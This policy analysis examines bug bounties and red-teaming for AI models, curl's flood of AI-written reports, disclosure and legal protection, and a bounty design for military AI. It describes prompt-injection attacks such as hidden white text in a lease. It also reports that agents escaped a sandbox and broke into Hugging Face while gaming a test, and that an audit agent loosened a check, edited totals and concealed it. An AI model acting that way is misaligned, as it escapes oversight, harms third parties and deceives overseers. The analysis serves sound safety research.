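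Testers can also reuse old attacks on new models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed their selected attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. About 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But replaying attacks that beat weak models can make a strong model look safer than it is. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

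AI agents can also hunt for ordinary software flaws. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that all-AI teams scored well in security contests but were limited by their knowledge of the field. On the hardest and most realistic challenge examined, they understood the overall design, but many failed to act on the details. This was partly because the organisers had withheld administrator rights as a precaution, which seems to have stopped the agents from using some tools. Anyone who uses an agent as a tester has to decide how much access to give it, because the permissions that make it a better tester also let it do more damage.

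Automation saves bounty researchers effort, so sponsors should expect more reports, both good and bad. Huntr's contest banned bots and scripts under a "humans only" rule, but in an ordinary bounty such a rule would be hard to enforce and would keep out useful findings. A sponsor could instead run its own automated attacks before opening the bounty, fix the flaws it can, and exclude the others it found as known issues. Researchers would then earn money only for flaws the automated attacks had missed. Those would be harder to find, so rewards would probably have to rise.

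### Can a bounty replace in-house testing?

Supporters of outside testing argue that developers cannot foresee every way people will use a general-purpose model. Longpre and colleagues add that outsiders bring wider knowledge, new approaches, independence and speed. A bounty also continues after the red team finishes, which matters because the developer may replace the model a month later, making the team's report out of date.

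Independence is a weaker argument for bounties. A bounty hunter has no manager pushing to launch on time, but the sponsor still sets the scope, judges the reports and may forbid publication. Competition organisers can have conflicts of interest too. Gray Swan sells its services to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan announced in December 2026 that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy (Gray Swan (2026)).

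Critics of bounties point to uneven coverage. Even in Gray Swan's follow-up competition, where the organisers hid model names and varied which model each entrant saw first, a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Researchers in an open bounty are even freer to ignore dull or badly paid parts of a product. Outsiders also have limited access. Someone who sees only an assistant's summary of a document can't tell whether the model obeyed text hidden in it or the software cut the document short, so the company may repair the wrong part.

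Managers may also be tempted to replace in-house red-teaming with a bounty to save money. If a red team costs $100 an hour per person, four people working 40 hours a week for three weeks would cost $48,000, whatever they found. Nine bounty reports at $500 each would cost $4,500, plus the staff time to check them. Before staff time, the bounty would cost about a tenth as much, but it would not have tested 20 methods consistently, and its cost would also be low if few people took part.

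In-house testing can be poor too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that red-teaming may be more of a performance than a way to reduce risk. It also notes that testers often focus on the model and neglect the system around it, and that most testing is in English. These weaknesses are a good reason to add a bounty while keeping the red team. A company that has already fixed what its own testers found will pay outsiders mainly for what those testers missed, and it will have staff who can understand the reports.

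### Can a bounty find harm that nobody provokes?

Most bounties ask researchers to act as attackers, but an agent can also do harm while following an ordinary instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, with reduced safeguards, could break into software. Agents escaped the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and no human had directed them to attack the company.

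A bounty on OpenAI's products would have been very unlikely to catch this in advance. Outsiders had no access to the main model involved, which was for internal use only. The agents responsible also used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, which an unpaid researcher would struggle to afford. A conventional software bounty might have found some of the security holes the agents exploited, but it would not have shown that the agents were willing to exploit them.

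OpenAI's safety bounty also requires that an attacker be able to abuse the flaw and that researchers be able to reproduce it consistently, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Unless OpenAI made an exception, a user whose agent deleted the wrong files for no clear reason would have to show how someone could cause the deletion on purpose.

Rare behaviour is hard for any individual to find. If an agent does something dangerous in one in 10,000 long tasks, a researcher who runs 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A developer whose customers run a million such tasks can expect about 100 cases, though it will see only those its monitoring detects.

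From 5 August to 9 September 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a "misalignment bounty" that paid for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals without a contrived prompt. Entrants supplied a task and a self-contained computer environment, and Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in it. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards of $250 to $1,000, totalling $3,750.

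In one winning entry, the agent had to audit transactions and get its report past an automatic checker. The checker rejected the audit for finding too few anomalies. The agent then lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000 and edited the total in the report by hand. It later said that it had completed the task, but mentioned neither change. It also found and fixed a real fault in the audit program. Nobody had told the agent to cheat, but the entrant had set up the situation so that cheating was the easy way to pass.

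The agents in OpenAI's tests faced a similar pressure. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Bounty organisers could therefore look for some unprovoked harm by paying people to design ordinary tasks that are very hard or impossible to complete honestly.

Such a bounty would show that an agent can misbehave, but not how often it does. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could keep adjusting a task until the agent misbehaved, and that this differs from finding unprompted misbehaviour in real-world use. Measuring frequency requires running a fixed set of tasks many times and counting every result. Gray Swan has begun to do this for reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. It found rates of 0.7%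 to 9.5% for the five best-performing models it named, all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Finding out why an agent misbehaved takes more access than any bounty offers. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

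Even a company with full access to its own systems can fail to recognise a serious problem. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and after OpenAI's own security monitoring raised an alarm.

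## What happens after a flaw is reported, and how are finders protected?

A company that accepts a report about a model still has to find someone who can repair the fault, check that the repair works and decide whom to warn. The curl project did all of this for Kurosawa's flaw in 23 days. Model developers can often only reduce an attack's success rate, so work on a report may have no clear end, and a finder who has promised to keep quiet may have to do so indefinitely. Companies also have far more reports to check than they used to, because AI tools have made reports easier to write.

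### One model report from start to finish

Suppose the researcher in Lisbon sends the makers of the property managers' assistant a Portuguese lease with a line in white text telling the assistant to leave out the clause on rent increases. The company's triager opens the lease in 20 fresh sessions, and the assistant omits the clause from 14 of the summaries. The same trick in English works once in 20 attempts.

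Seven other people have already reported hidden-text attacks, so the company could reject the report about the Portuguese lease as a duplicate. But a fix tested only in English might not stop the Portuguese attack, which is a good reason to accept the report as a separate flaw.

The triager then has to decide who should act. The company wrote the assistant's instructions and the software that reads documents, but it bought the model from a developer. The company can remove white text from documents within days. Only the developer can change how the model treats instructions in Portuguese, and the developer's other customers probably have the same problem. The company should therefore fix what it can and send the report to the developer.

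The company should also pay the researcher at this point. If it waited for a complete fix, as curl did, the payment would depend on a developer that has no obligation to the researcher and may never explain what it changed.

### The load from AI-written reports

Checking a report takes much longer than generating one. At curl, three or four people reviewed each report, and the process usually took 30 minutes to three hours, according to Xakep's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026). If each reviewer spent that long, a report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. In 2025 fewer than one report in 20 described a real vulnerability, so the team would have spent at least 30 hours, and perhaps 240, for each vulnerability it confirmed. These estimates are probably too high, because the team could dismiss the worst reports quickly.

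About a fifth of the reports in 2025 were obviously wrong and written by AI. Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení* (2026) describes one about a memory error in curl's handling of WebSocket, a type of web connection. The report had a clear structure, steps to reproduce the error and an account of the damage, but nothing it described happened in the code. Asking the sender for details only produced more text to check.

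curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in almost seven years. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to send in careless reports, whether or not AI had written them.

The number of reports fell at first, but within months it was higher than ever, even though curl no longer paid for them. The reports were also much better. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, from April 2026, gives the new figures, which compare with earlier years as follows.

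| | Until about 2024 | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that were real vulnerabilities | Over 15% | Under 5% | 15–16% |
| Average time between reports | Over 100 hours | 50 hours | 24 hours |

At the 2025 rates, curl would confirm fewer than nine vulnerabilities a year. At the April 2026 rates, it would confirm more than 50, and another 30% of reports, or about 110 a year, would describe ordinary bugs.

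Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the made-up reports had practically gone by October. The project had received hundreds of reports in a few months, all involving AI. They were mostly accurate but ran to hundreds of lines, and the tools were still bad at telling a vulnerability from a harmless bug. According to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), good reports take longer to assess than bad ones because the team can't simply dismiss them. Each takes hours or days, and few include a fix.

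Ending the bounty probably isn't why the reports improved. Maintainers of many other projects noticed the same change, and Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. The return of the reports suggests that many people send them for reasons other than money. If a sponsor stops paying, the number of reports may fall for a few weeks and then return to its previous level.

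Platforms have published little about the share of reports that are valid. On 27 March 2026, HackerOne stopped accepting new reports to the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid Kurosawa, saying that people were now finding flaws in open-source software faster than projects could fix them. About 80% of the fund's payouts had gone to finding flaws and 20% to repairing them. According to Root.cz, HackerOne did not publish a figure for valid reports. John Morello, a software executive, estimated that the share of valid reports had fallen from about 15% to under 5%. These figures nearly match curl's own for 2025, so his estimate may not be independent evidence about other projects.

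AI-written reports could be an even bigger problem for bounties on models, because a specialist may have to judge whether each answer is dangerous. Security researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues expected reports that differ only slightly to flood a reporting system. They suggested grouping reports by meaning, because a filter for exact copies would miss a reworded prompt.

### Remedies, and what they cost newcomers

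curl tried several remedies before it stopped paying. According to LWN, it first made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports nobody admitted it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some extent, but not well enough.

From 27 July 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, cut its public bug bounty rewards and opened a permanent invitation-only tier with higher pay and faster responses (GitHub, 2026). The public reward for a critical flaw fell to $10,000 from a range that had started at $20,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Before the change, GitHub had been receiving more reports, including many that lacked a demonstration, relied on attacks that would not work or covered problems it had already ruled out,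 according to Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026).

A researcher can qualify for the private tier in four ways. The same findings would earn much more from someone already in it:

| Findings needed to qualify | Total at public rates | Total at private rates |
|---|---|---|
| One critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |
| Two high | $10,000 | $40,000 |
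| Four medium | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Seven low | $1,750 | $7,000 |

A newcomer who qualifies with four medium findings therefore earns $22,000 less than an insider would for the same work. In its announcement, GitHub did not promise an invitation to everyone who qualifies.

GitHub also began to limit reports from people whose HackerOne record is below a level it has not disclosed. They get up to four initial submissions to establish a record. If each of a newcomer's reports had a 15% chance of being valid, about the rate at curl in April, the chance that all four were invalid would be 52% (0.85^4). HackerOne's general rules allow four trial reports in any 30 days, so the newcomer may be able to try again later.

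The limit makes sense for software, where a person's record partly predicts the quality of their next report. It would work badly for a bounty on getting models to give dangerous biological answers. A biologist with an excellent finding may have no record on HackerOne, and a website specialist with a high score may be unable to tell a real protocol from nonsense. Organisers of a model bounty could instead ask new entrants for a short recording of the attack working in a fresh session, which takes less time to check than a long written argument.

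Another remedy is to make the sender check AI findings first. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, or about 16 each, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. Even organised scanning can produce a large batch. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The service rated 44 low and one medium, and included test cases and, for many findings, suggested fixes.

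As another remedy, curl moved in October to handle reports below high severity in public, so that more people could help. Such reports had made up over 90% of submissions in recent years. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. The project considered ignoring the least serious flaws, but someone else could then appeal and get them listed in the public catalogue anyway.

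### When is a model repaired?

The company and the model's developer could respond to the Portuguese lease in four main ways.

| Repair | What it would do | How an attacker might get round it | What it might spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Teach it to ignore instructions inside documents | Use another language or style | The model might also ignore a user's notes in the margin |
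| A new classifier | Block documents that seem to address an AI system | Split the instruction across several pages | It might block a lease for an AI company's office |
| Narrower tool permissions | Stop the assistant from opening other files | Leave out the clause, which needs no other file | Users would have to attach each file themselves |
| A change to the product | Remove white text before the model reads it | Use tiny black text or a footnote | It might delete harmless hidden text, such as image descriptions |

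Narrower permissions would not fix this flaw, because the damage is in the summary. They would limit what the next attack could do, so the company might narrow them anyway. Removing white text would block the attack in this lease but leave the model as easy to mislead as before.

Stricter safeguards can also block ordinary users, as Anthropic's prototype classifiers did. If the makers of the lease assistant measured only successful attacks, they could appear to fix the flaw by having the assistant refuse every document in Portuguese.

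A company should therefore decide, before it starts the repair, the highest attack success rate and the highest rate of wrongly blocked documents it will accept in a retest. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to see it fail 299 times in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. Likewise, if none of 299 harmless leases is blocked, the tester can be 95% confident that less than 1% of such leases would be wrongly blocked.

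Repeating the original lease 299 times would meet the required number of tests but prove little about new wordings. The tester should use many variants, including some written after the repair by a person who knows how it works. The Lisbon researcher is an obvious choice, and the company could pay a second reward for a way around the repair. Software researchers already attack repairs without being asked. Stenberg says that when curl announces a batch of fixes, people use AI tools to look for anything the fixes missed and for similar mistakes elsewhere.

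The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the classifier or the instructions, since any of these changes could bring the flaw back. It should also record the measured result, because "success rate down from 70% to below 1% on 60 variants" is more useful to a customer than "fixed".

### Flaws that affect several developers

The Portuguese attack might work on assistants from unrelated companies. Some products contain the same model, and even separate models can share weaknesses because they are often trained on similar text with similar methods. In Gray Swan's follow-up competition, one person's template worked on nine models.

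Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects those competitors. A researcher who wants to warn every company has to find and fill in each one's form. The 12 reporting systems they studied had 7 to 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

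In software, a CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Kurosawa's entry could list the affected versions of curl because each copy either had the mistake or did not. An AI model may fail on 14 of 20 attempts, which makes it hard to class as either vulnerable or safe. Its developer may also update it without a visible version number, so outsiders cannot later check whether a report was true.

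CVE numbers still suit some flaws in AI products, such as a tool that fails to check file permissions. But if every reworded jailbreak got its own number, developers would face the same stream of minor entries that the curl project says it cannot ignore.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI as a shared form for reporting AI flaws. They designed it to accept almost any kind of flaw, following the broad definition in a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. Reporters first indicate whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which further questions they see.

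FLARE-AI's form has only six required fields, which cover basic facts such as the affected system, the type of flaw and its effects. The full form has up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, session identifiers that help a developer find the relevant logs, and plans for publication. The reporter can download the completed report and keep it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and public databases. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

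A sample report describes a real type of attack, in which a researcher recovers part of an OpenAI model's weights through the company's API. Because the report uses a standard form, software can read its fields and send it to the right company. But the field for the affected system lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, while according to the description the weights came from two other models, ada and babbage. Someone who relied on the field alone might test the wrong model.

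Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form between June and August 2025 with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. They asked for an "unknown" option and for space to explain each uploaded file, among other changes. The tests improved the form, but they did not measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the experts were from North America and Europe. FLARE-AI can speed up repairs only if companies act on the reports they receive.

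Two of the experts came from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long helped software companies deal with shared flaws. Coordinators wanted the form to record whether the researcher had already told another company or agency, to avoid duplicate work. Coordinators and developers also stressed the need to know whether a flaw was already public or soon would be. Of the existing forms, only CERT's and Google's included this question. If the Lisbon researcher planned to publish on Friday, every company with a similar assistant would need to know before then.

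### Are finders legally protected?

A researcher may break the law or a company's terms while looking for a flaw, depending on how they test. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. A person who types a jailbreak into a chatbot through their own account has permission to use the service, and since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Van Buren v. United States, merely breaking rules about how to use such access is less likely to count as a crime.

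Tests on agents are riskier. If a researcher's planted text makes an agent open a stranger's mailbox, the researcher has accessed data without permission. This is a good reason to use only test accounts, as OpenAI requires.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing them, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests a model for bias.

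Copyright law adds a second risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, with limited exceptions for research. It is doubtful that a model's refusal counts as such a lock. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exception for research on AI bias and similar harms. It thought the obstacles came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, which an exception would not remove.

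A company's safe harbour can deal with those obstacles, but if the programme's rules exclude jailbreaks, a researcher who tries one may not be covered. Anonymous reporting would reduce the risk, but Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 systems allowed it. They also changed a heading in their own form from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original could read like a confession by the person reporting the flaw.

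In March 2024, Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for doing so. The second promise is harder to keep, because a company's software may not be able to distinguish a researcher from a criminal who types the same prompt. They proposed letting trusted outside bodies approve researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues still described safe harbours as essential and questions about researchers' liability as difficult.

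No company can promise researchers protection from every law, including those against possessing child sexual abuse material. Child-safety organisations therefore advised FLARE-AI's developers to send researchers to the proper authorities with the evidence and give the model's developer only a note that the model had produced such material. FLARE-AI now stops these reports at the first step and tells the people filing them where to take them instead.

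### Should a flaw stay secret?

Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw usually ends with a fix and a public notice. But the non-disclosure agreement for Anthropic's jailbreak bounty requires participants to get permission before revealing a jailbreak, even after it is fixed.

The companies have a good case for keeping some details secret. Installing the new version of curl protects a user from Kurosawa's flaw, but a jailbreak that the developer has blocked in one model may still work on a competitor's model or on an older model that people run themselves. Slightly rewording the jailbreak may also get it past the fix. If the jailbreak produces instructions for a biological weapon, publishing the prompt and the answer could immediately help a criminal.

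Researchers reply that outsiders cannot check a repair they know nothing about. Without disclosure, researchers also lose the chance to compare defences or show future employers their work. Experience with software suggests that disclosure puts useful pressure on companies. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found it greatly speeds up repairs.

Secrecy also protects less when other people can easily find the same flaw. According to Elektroniktidningen, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the web software HAProxy, argues that keeping a flaw quiet is pointless if widely available tools can find it, because somebody else may publish it the next day. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that hundreds of people could stumble on. It is much weaker for a jailbreak that took an expert months to find, since delaying publication might keep it from attackers for a long time.

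The non-disclosure agreements may also prevent warnings that would make people safer. If a participant in Anthropic's bounty finds that a jailbreak also works on Google's model, the agreement appears to bar them from telling Google unless Anthropic agrees. Anthropic could add an exception for confidential reports to other affected developers, so that Google could fix its model without the dangerous prompt becoming public.

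The companies could also publish a notice that gives the affected model, the date of the report, the seriousness of the flaw and the attack's success rate before and after the repair, but leaves out the prompt and the answers. Researchers could then show that they had found something, and customers could see how long the repair took. For the few jailbreaks that remain dangerous after a repair, an independent specialist could decide whether to release more, since the developer has its own reputation to protect.

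## How could a bounty work for models in military use?

The CDAO would probably learn most by inviting vetted researchers to attack an unclassified copy of one of its AI systems, then having cleared staff try the successful attacks against the real system. This would still miss some flaws, and it would work only if suppliers agreed to let outsiders test their models and to act on the results.

### Which version should researchers attack?

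The models on GenAI.mil differ somewhat from the ones the public uses. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes a special version of Gemini and a product called ChatGPT Mil, meant for unclassified work such as planning and logistics. Staff can upload files to ChatGPT Mil and build custom assistants on it, so the department may end up with many configurations of one model. The CDAO could choose among three kinds of target for a bounty.

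| Target | What it would show | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's public model | Weaknesses that the military version may share | Little to set up, but it repeats the vendor's own testing and leaves out the department's tools and documents |
| The department's configured version | Flaws in the system that staff actually use | Researchers could see or damage real data, so few people could take part |
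| An unclassified replica | Flaws in the model, instructions and tools together | The department must build it and keep it up to date, and it misses whatever the builders leave out |

The department would learn something from attacks on the public model, because weaknesses in generative AI can persist across model versions and deployments, according to *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND. But testers could not use the public model to find out whether a military assistant lets a clerk open another unit's files.

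A replica could show this if its permissions match the real ones, but they often won't. A clerk who has changed jobs twice may still have access to both old units' records, which a new test account would not have.

A subtler problem is that invented documents can make a replica's results misleading. An assistant that searches a large collection passes only the best matches to the model. In a replica with 200 documents, a planted page about fuel might come up whenever anyone asks about fuel. Among 200,000 real documents, hundreds of others could rank above it, so the planted text would never reach the model and the replica would exaggerate the danger. The replica could also understate the danger, because real records contain bad scans and old abbreviations that people wouldn't think to include in invented ones.

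The replica should also run the same surrounding software as the real system. Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Half of those disclosed in 2026 were in frameworks for connecting models to tools and to each other. Attackers had exploited only a handful, but testing a replica with a different framework would miss the flaws in the real system's framework.

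Cleared staff could find the exaggerated results by repeating each successful attack on the real system. They would also need to run their own tests to find flaws that exist only in that system.

A bounty's results would go out of date when the department changed models. In March 2026 the Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude, which was deeply embedded in classified systems, according to WTOP's *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). By September, 90% of the classified AI workload had been moved off Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). The CDAO should therefore name the exact model version in the bounty's rules and set aside money to test its replacement.

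### Who should be allowed in?

Opening the bounty to the public would bring in the widest range of skills and languages. It would also show foreign intelligence services which tools and instructions the department uses. A spy could join under a false name and keep any flaws they found secret. This matters little if the target is a public model, which a spy can already attack without joining, but it is a serious objection to giving everyone a replica of the department's system.

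Vetting reduces the risk, but it requires background checks and leaves fewer participants. If 40 vetted researchers all failed to hijack an assistant, the 95% upper bound on a similar person's chance of success would be 7.2%, compared with 1.6% for the 183 people in Anthropic's first trial. A rule that admitted only Americans would also exclude people like the researcher in Lisbon, who found a flaw because they worked in Portuguese.

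Cleared staff could test classified systems directly, and they would know which wrong answers could endanger a mission. But they are few, they have other jobs, and the department would again have to settle whether it may pay government employees for findings. A test open only to them would be closer to red-teaming than to a bounty. They would be more useful repeating and extending the outsiders' attacks.

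### Who owns a flaw?

When a vendor supplies the model and the department supplies the instructions and tools, "owning" a flaw could mean having to fix it, having a right to know about it, or deciding who else can be told about it.

A triager can often find out who can fix a flaw by changing one part of the system at a time. If the attack still works after the triager removes the department's instructions, at least part of the flaw is in the vendor's model. If the attack works only when a certain tool has broad permissions, the department can narrow those permissions.

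Some flaws arise from the combination of the vendor's model and the department's instructions. Suppose the department tells an assistant to "follow the guidance in attached documents", and the model then obeys a line that an attacker has hidden in an invoice. The vendor could argue that its model did what the department asked, and the department could reply that a competent model should recognise an attack. A contract could avoid this dispute by giving both sides every report and requiring each to fix what it can.

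In section 1544, Congress told the department to write a policy for contracting officials on data rights where government and commercial material mix. That policy concerns algorithms that companies supply to the department's data repositories. It would be a useful model for a clause on bounty reports, but it would not settle who has to fix the reported flaws.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, seemed to put the responsibility on companies when he said on 4 June 2026 that they had to be "careful and thoughtful about what they're doing" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was talking about the "weaponization potential" of powerful new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders might use for hacking. He was not discussing mistakes in the department's own configurations, and a vendor cannot correct a permission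 that the department has set.

### What would the contract have to permit?

Public accounts of the Pentagon's AI contracts mostly concern what the military may do with the models. According to NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, Michael expects suppliers to allow "all lawful purposes" and named OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as willing to work on the department's terms. He was describing the terms in an interview, and their exact wording matters. A right to use a model for any lawful purpose probably lets the department's own staff test it. It is much less clear that the department could give outside researchers access, and the phrase does not require a vendor to fix anything.

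AI companies' ordinary usage policies generally forbid customers from bypassing safeguards without permission. A negotiated military contract may override those policies, but researchers should not have to guess whether it does. The contract should cover at least the following.

| Term | What it should provide | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Approved outsiders may attack named versions, and the vendor will not sue them or close their accounts for it | The vendor loses some control over who probes its model |
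| Data sharing | Both sides receive each valid report and the logs needed to reproduce it | Logs may contain military data or details of the vendor's safeguards |
| Repair | The vendor must bring an attack's success rate below an agreed level by a deadline | A higher price, and perhaps a model that refuses more legitimate requests |
| Retesting | The department may rerun old attacks before it accepts a new version | Slower updates, including those that repair other flaws |

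The repair term uses a success rate because Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that developers can only partly patch many AI vulnerabilities. If the vendor missed the target, the department would need the right to restrict or switch off the affected function. Ideally, it could also pay less while the function was off.

A joint programme would also need a single secrecy rule. Terms can vary even within one company. Anthropic's biology bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement, while its channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 does not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the hacking channel pays nothing and lets people publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. This makes it a vulnerability disclosure programme. For an unclassified replica, the CDAO could adopt similar publication terms and withhold only findings that also reveal something about the real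 system.

Section 1542 covers only new contracts, so the CDAO would have to negotiate an amendment to any existing one, and the vendor could ask for something in return.

### How could the department pay?

The simplest route is for the department to contract with a bounty platform, as it did for Hack the Pentagon. It would need no new prize authority. The main drawback is overhead, which made up about half the cost of that first exercise.

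The alternative is section 4025 of title 10, the prize law that Congress cited for its competition on detecting AI-generated material. It lets the department reward outstanding achievements in research and technology development. A new method of hijacking agents might qualify, but finding a missing permission check would be hard to describe as outstanding. Prizes also suit a contest with a closing date better than a bounty that pays for each flaw over several years. The CDAO would probably need help from officials who hold the prize authority. The most obvious is Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, because Congress made his office responsible for the detection competition.

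The department could sensibly use the platform for ordinary payments and reserve a prize for a method from which it learns something new. The rules would also have to prevent double payment when a flaw qualifies for the vendor's own bounty. The department could pay the full reward and recover part of it from the vendor, so the researcher does not have to wait while the department and the vendor argue over the split.

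### Would the government disclose a useful flaw or keep it?

Suppose a researcher finds that a phrase in a delivery note makes an assistant misreport quantities, and American intelligence officers believe a foreign army's supply system uses a copy of the same model. If the department tells the vendor, the vendor's fix may protect both armies. If it keeps quiet, American intelligence may be able to exploit the flaw, but American supply staff remain exposed to it.

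The adversary might not need an identical copy. Some attacks in Gray Swan's competitions worked on many models, so an attack on an American model could also work on a different foreign one.

The federal government has a procedure for making this choice about software flaws, the vulnerabilities equities process. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), applies when the government learns of a new vulnerability that is not publicly known. The agency that holds the flaw submits it, other agencies state their interests, and a review board decides whether to disclose it or keep it secret for a time. The charter favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

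Officials weigh four groups of interests, or "equities": defence; intelligence and law enforcement operations; commerce; and relations with other countries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. It also has an interest in keeping some flaws secret, because it can use them in its own operations. A June 2026 executive order gave it the job of deciding, using a classified benchmark, which new models have advanced hacking abilities (Hickok 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). The department would therefore have competing interests in any argument about a flaw in a model.

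The process clearly covers some of these flaws, such as a missing permission check in an assistant's software, but it may not cover a planted phrase that misleads the model. The charter covers vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies", which could include a model, but it excludes some cases of poor configuration and misuse of a product's available features. The Shostack + Friends Blog notes that the process deals with vulnerabilities, not with flaws or design trade-offs. A lawyer could argue that a model that follows text in a document is misusing an available feature.

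If the process doesn't apply, its preference for disclosure doesn't either. An agency could keep the phrase secret without any review by the others.

Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026, might offer another route, although it is meant for software vulnerabilities that AI tools have found rather than flaws in AI itself. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Pentagon manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. They want to use it to check the vulnerabilities and pass them to the companies that can repair them.

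The case for keeping flaws secret is also getting weaker. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Anthropic Mythos* predicts that AI tools will find and close many software flaws that governments have been saving for years. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) likewise argues that the expected surge in discoveries requires the United States to change how it retains vulnerabilities. Neither argument is specific to flaws in models, which are harder to repair, so a secret one might stay useful for longer.

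The CDAO could have the bounty platform send every report to the vendor and the department at the same time. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, so the review board would have nothing left to decide. The government would occasionally lose an intelligence tool, but researchers could be confident that they were helping to repair a system rather than to attack one. Many would probably refuse to take part without that assurance.

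### An illustrative scope

The following example rules are for a bounty on a logistics assistant. The assistant and all the numbers are invented. The assistant reads delivery notes and stock records, answers questions about spare parts, and drafts orders to move parts between bases. A supply officer approves each order.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Assets | A replica of release 3, with one named model version, the same instructions and software, and 5,000 invented records. The live system is out of bounds. |
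| Entrants | 40 vetted researchers for six weeks, with a new round when the model changes |
| Accepted flaws | Planted text that alters an order or answer; access to records without permission; a repeated error in part numbers, quantities or destinations |
| Exclusions | Jailbreaks with no effect on orders or records; leaked instructions; single mistakes; listed known issues; attempts to overload the system or deceive staff |
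| Trial counts | Planted text: 20 fresh sessions, run by staff with varied requests. Repeated errors: at least 3 in 300 ordinary requests. Permission flaws: one successful repetition. |
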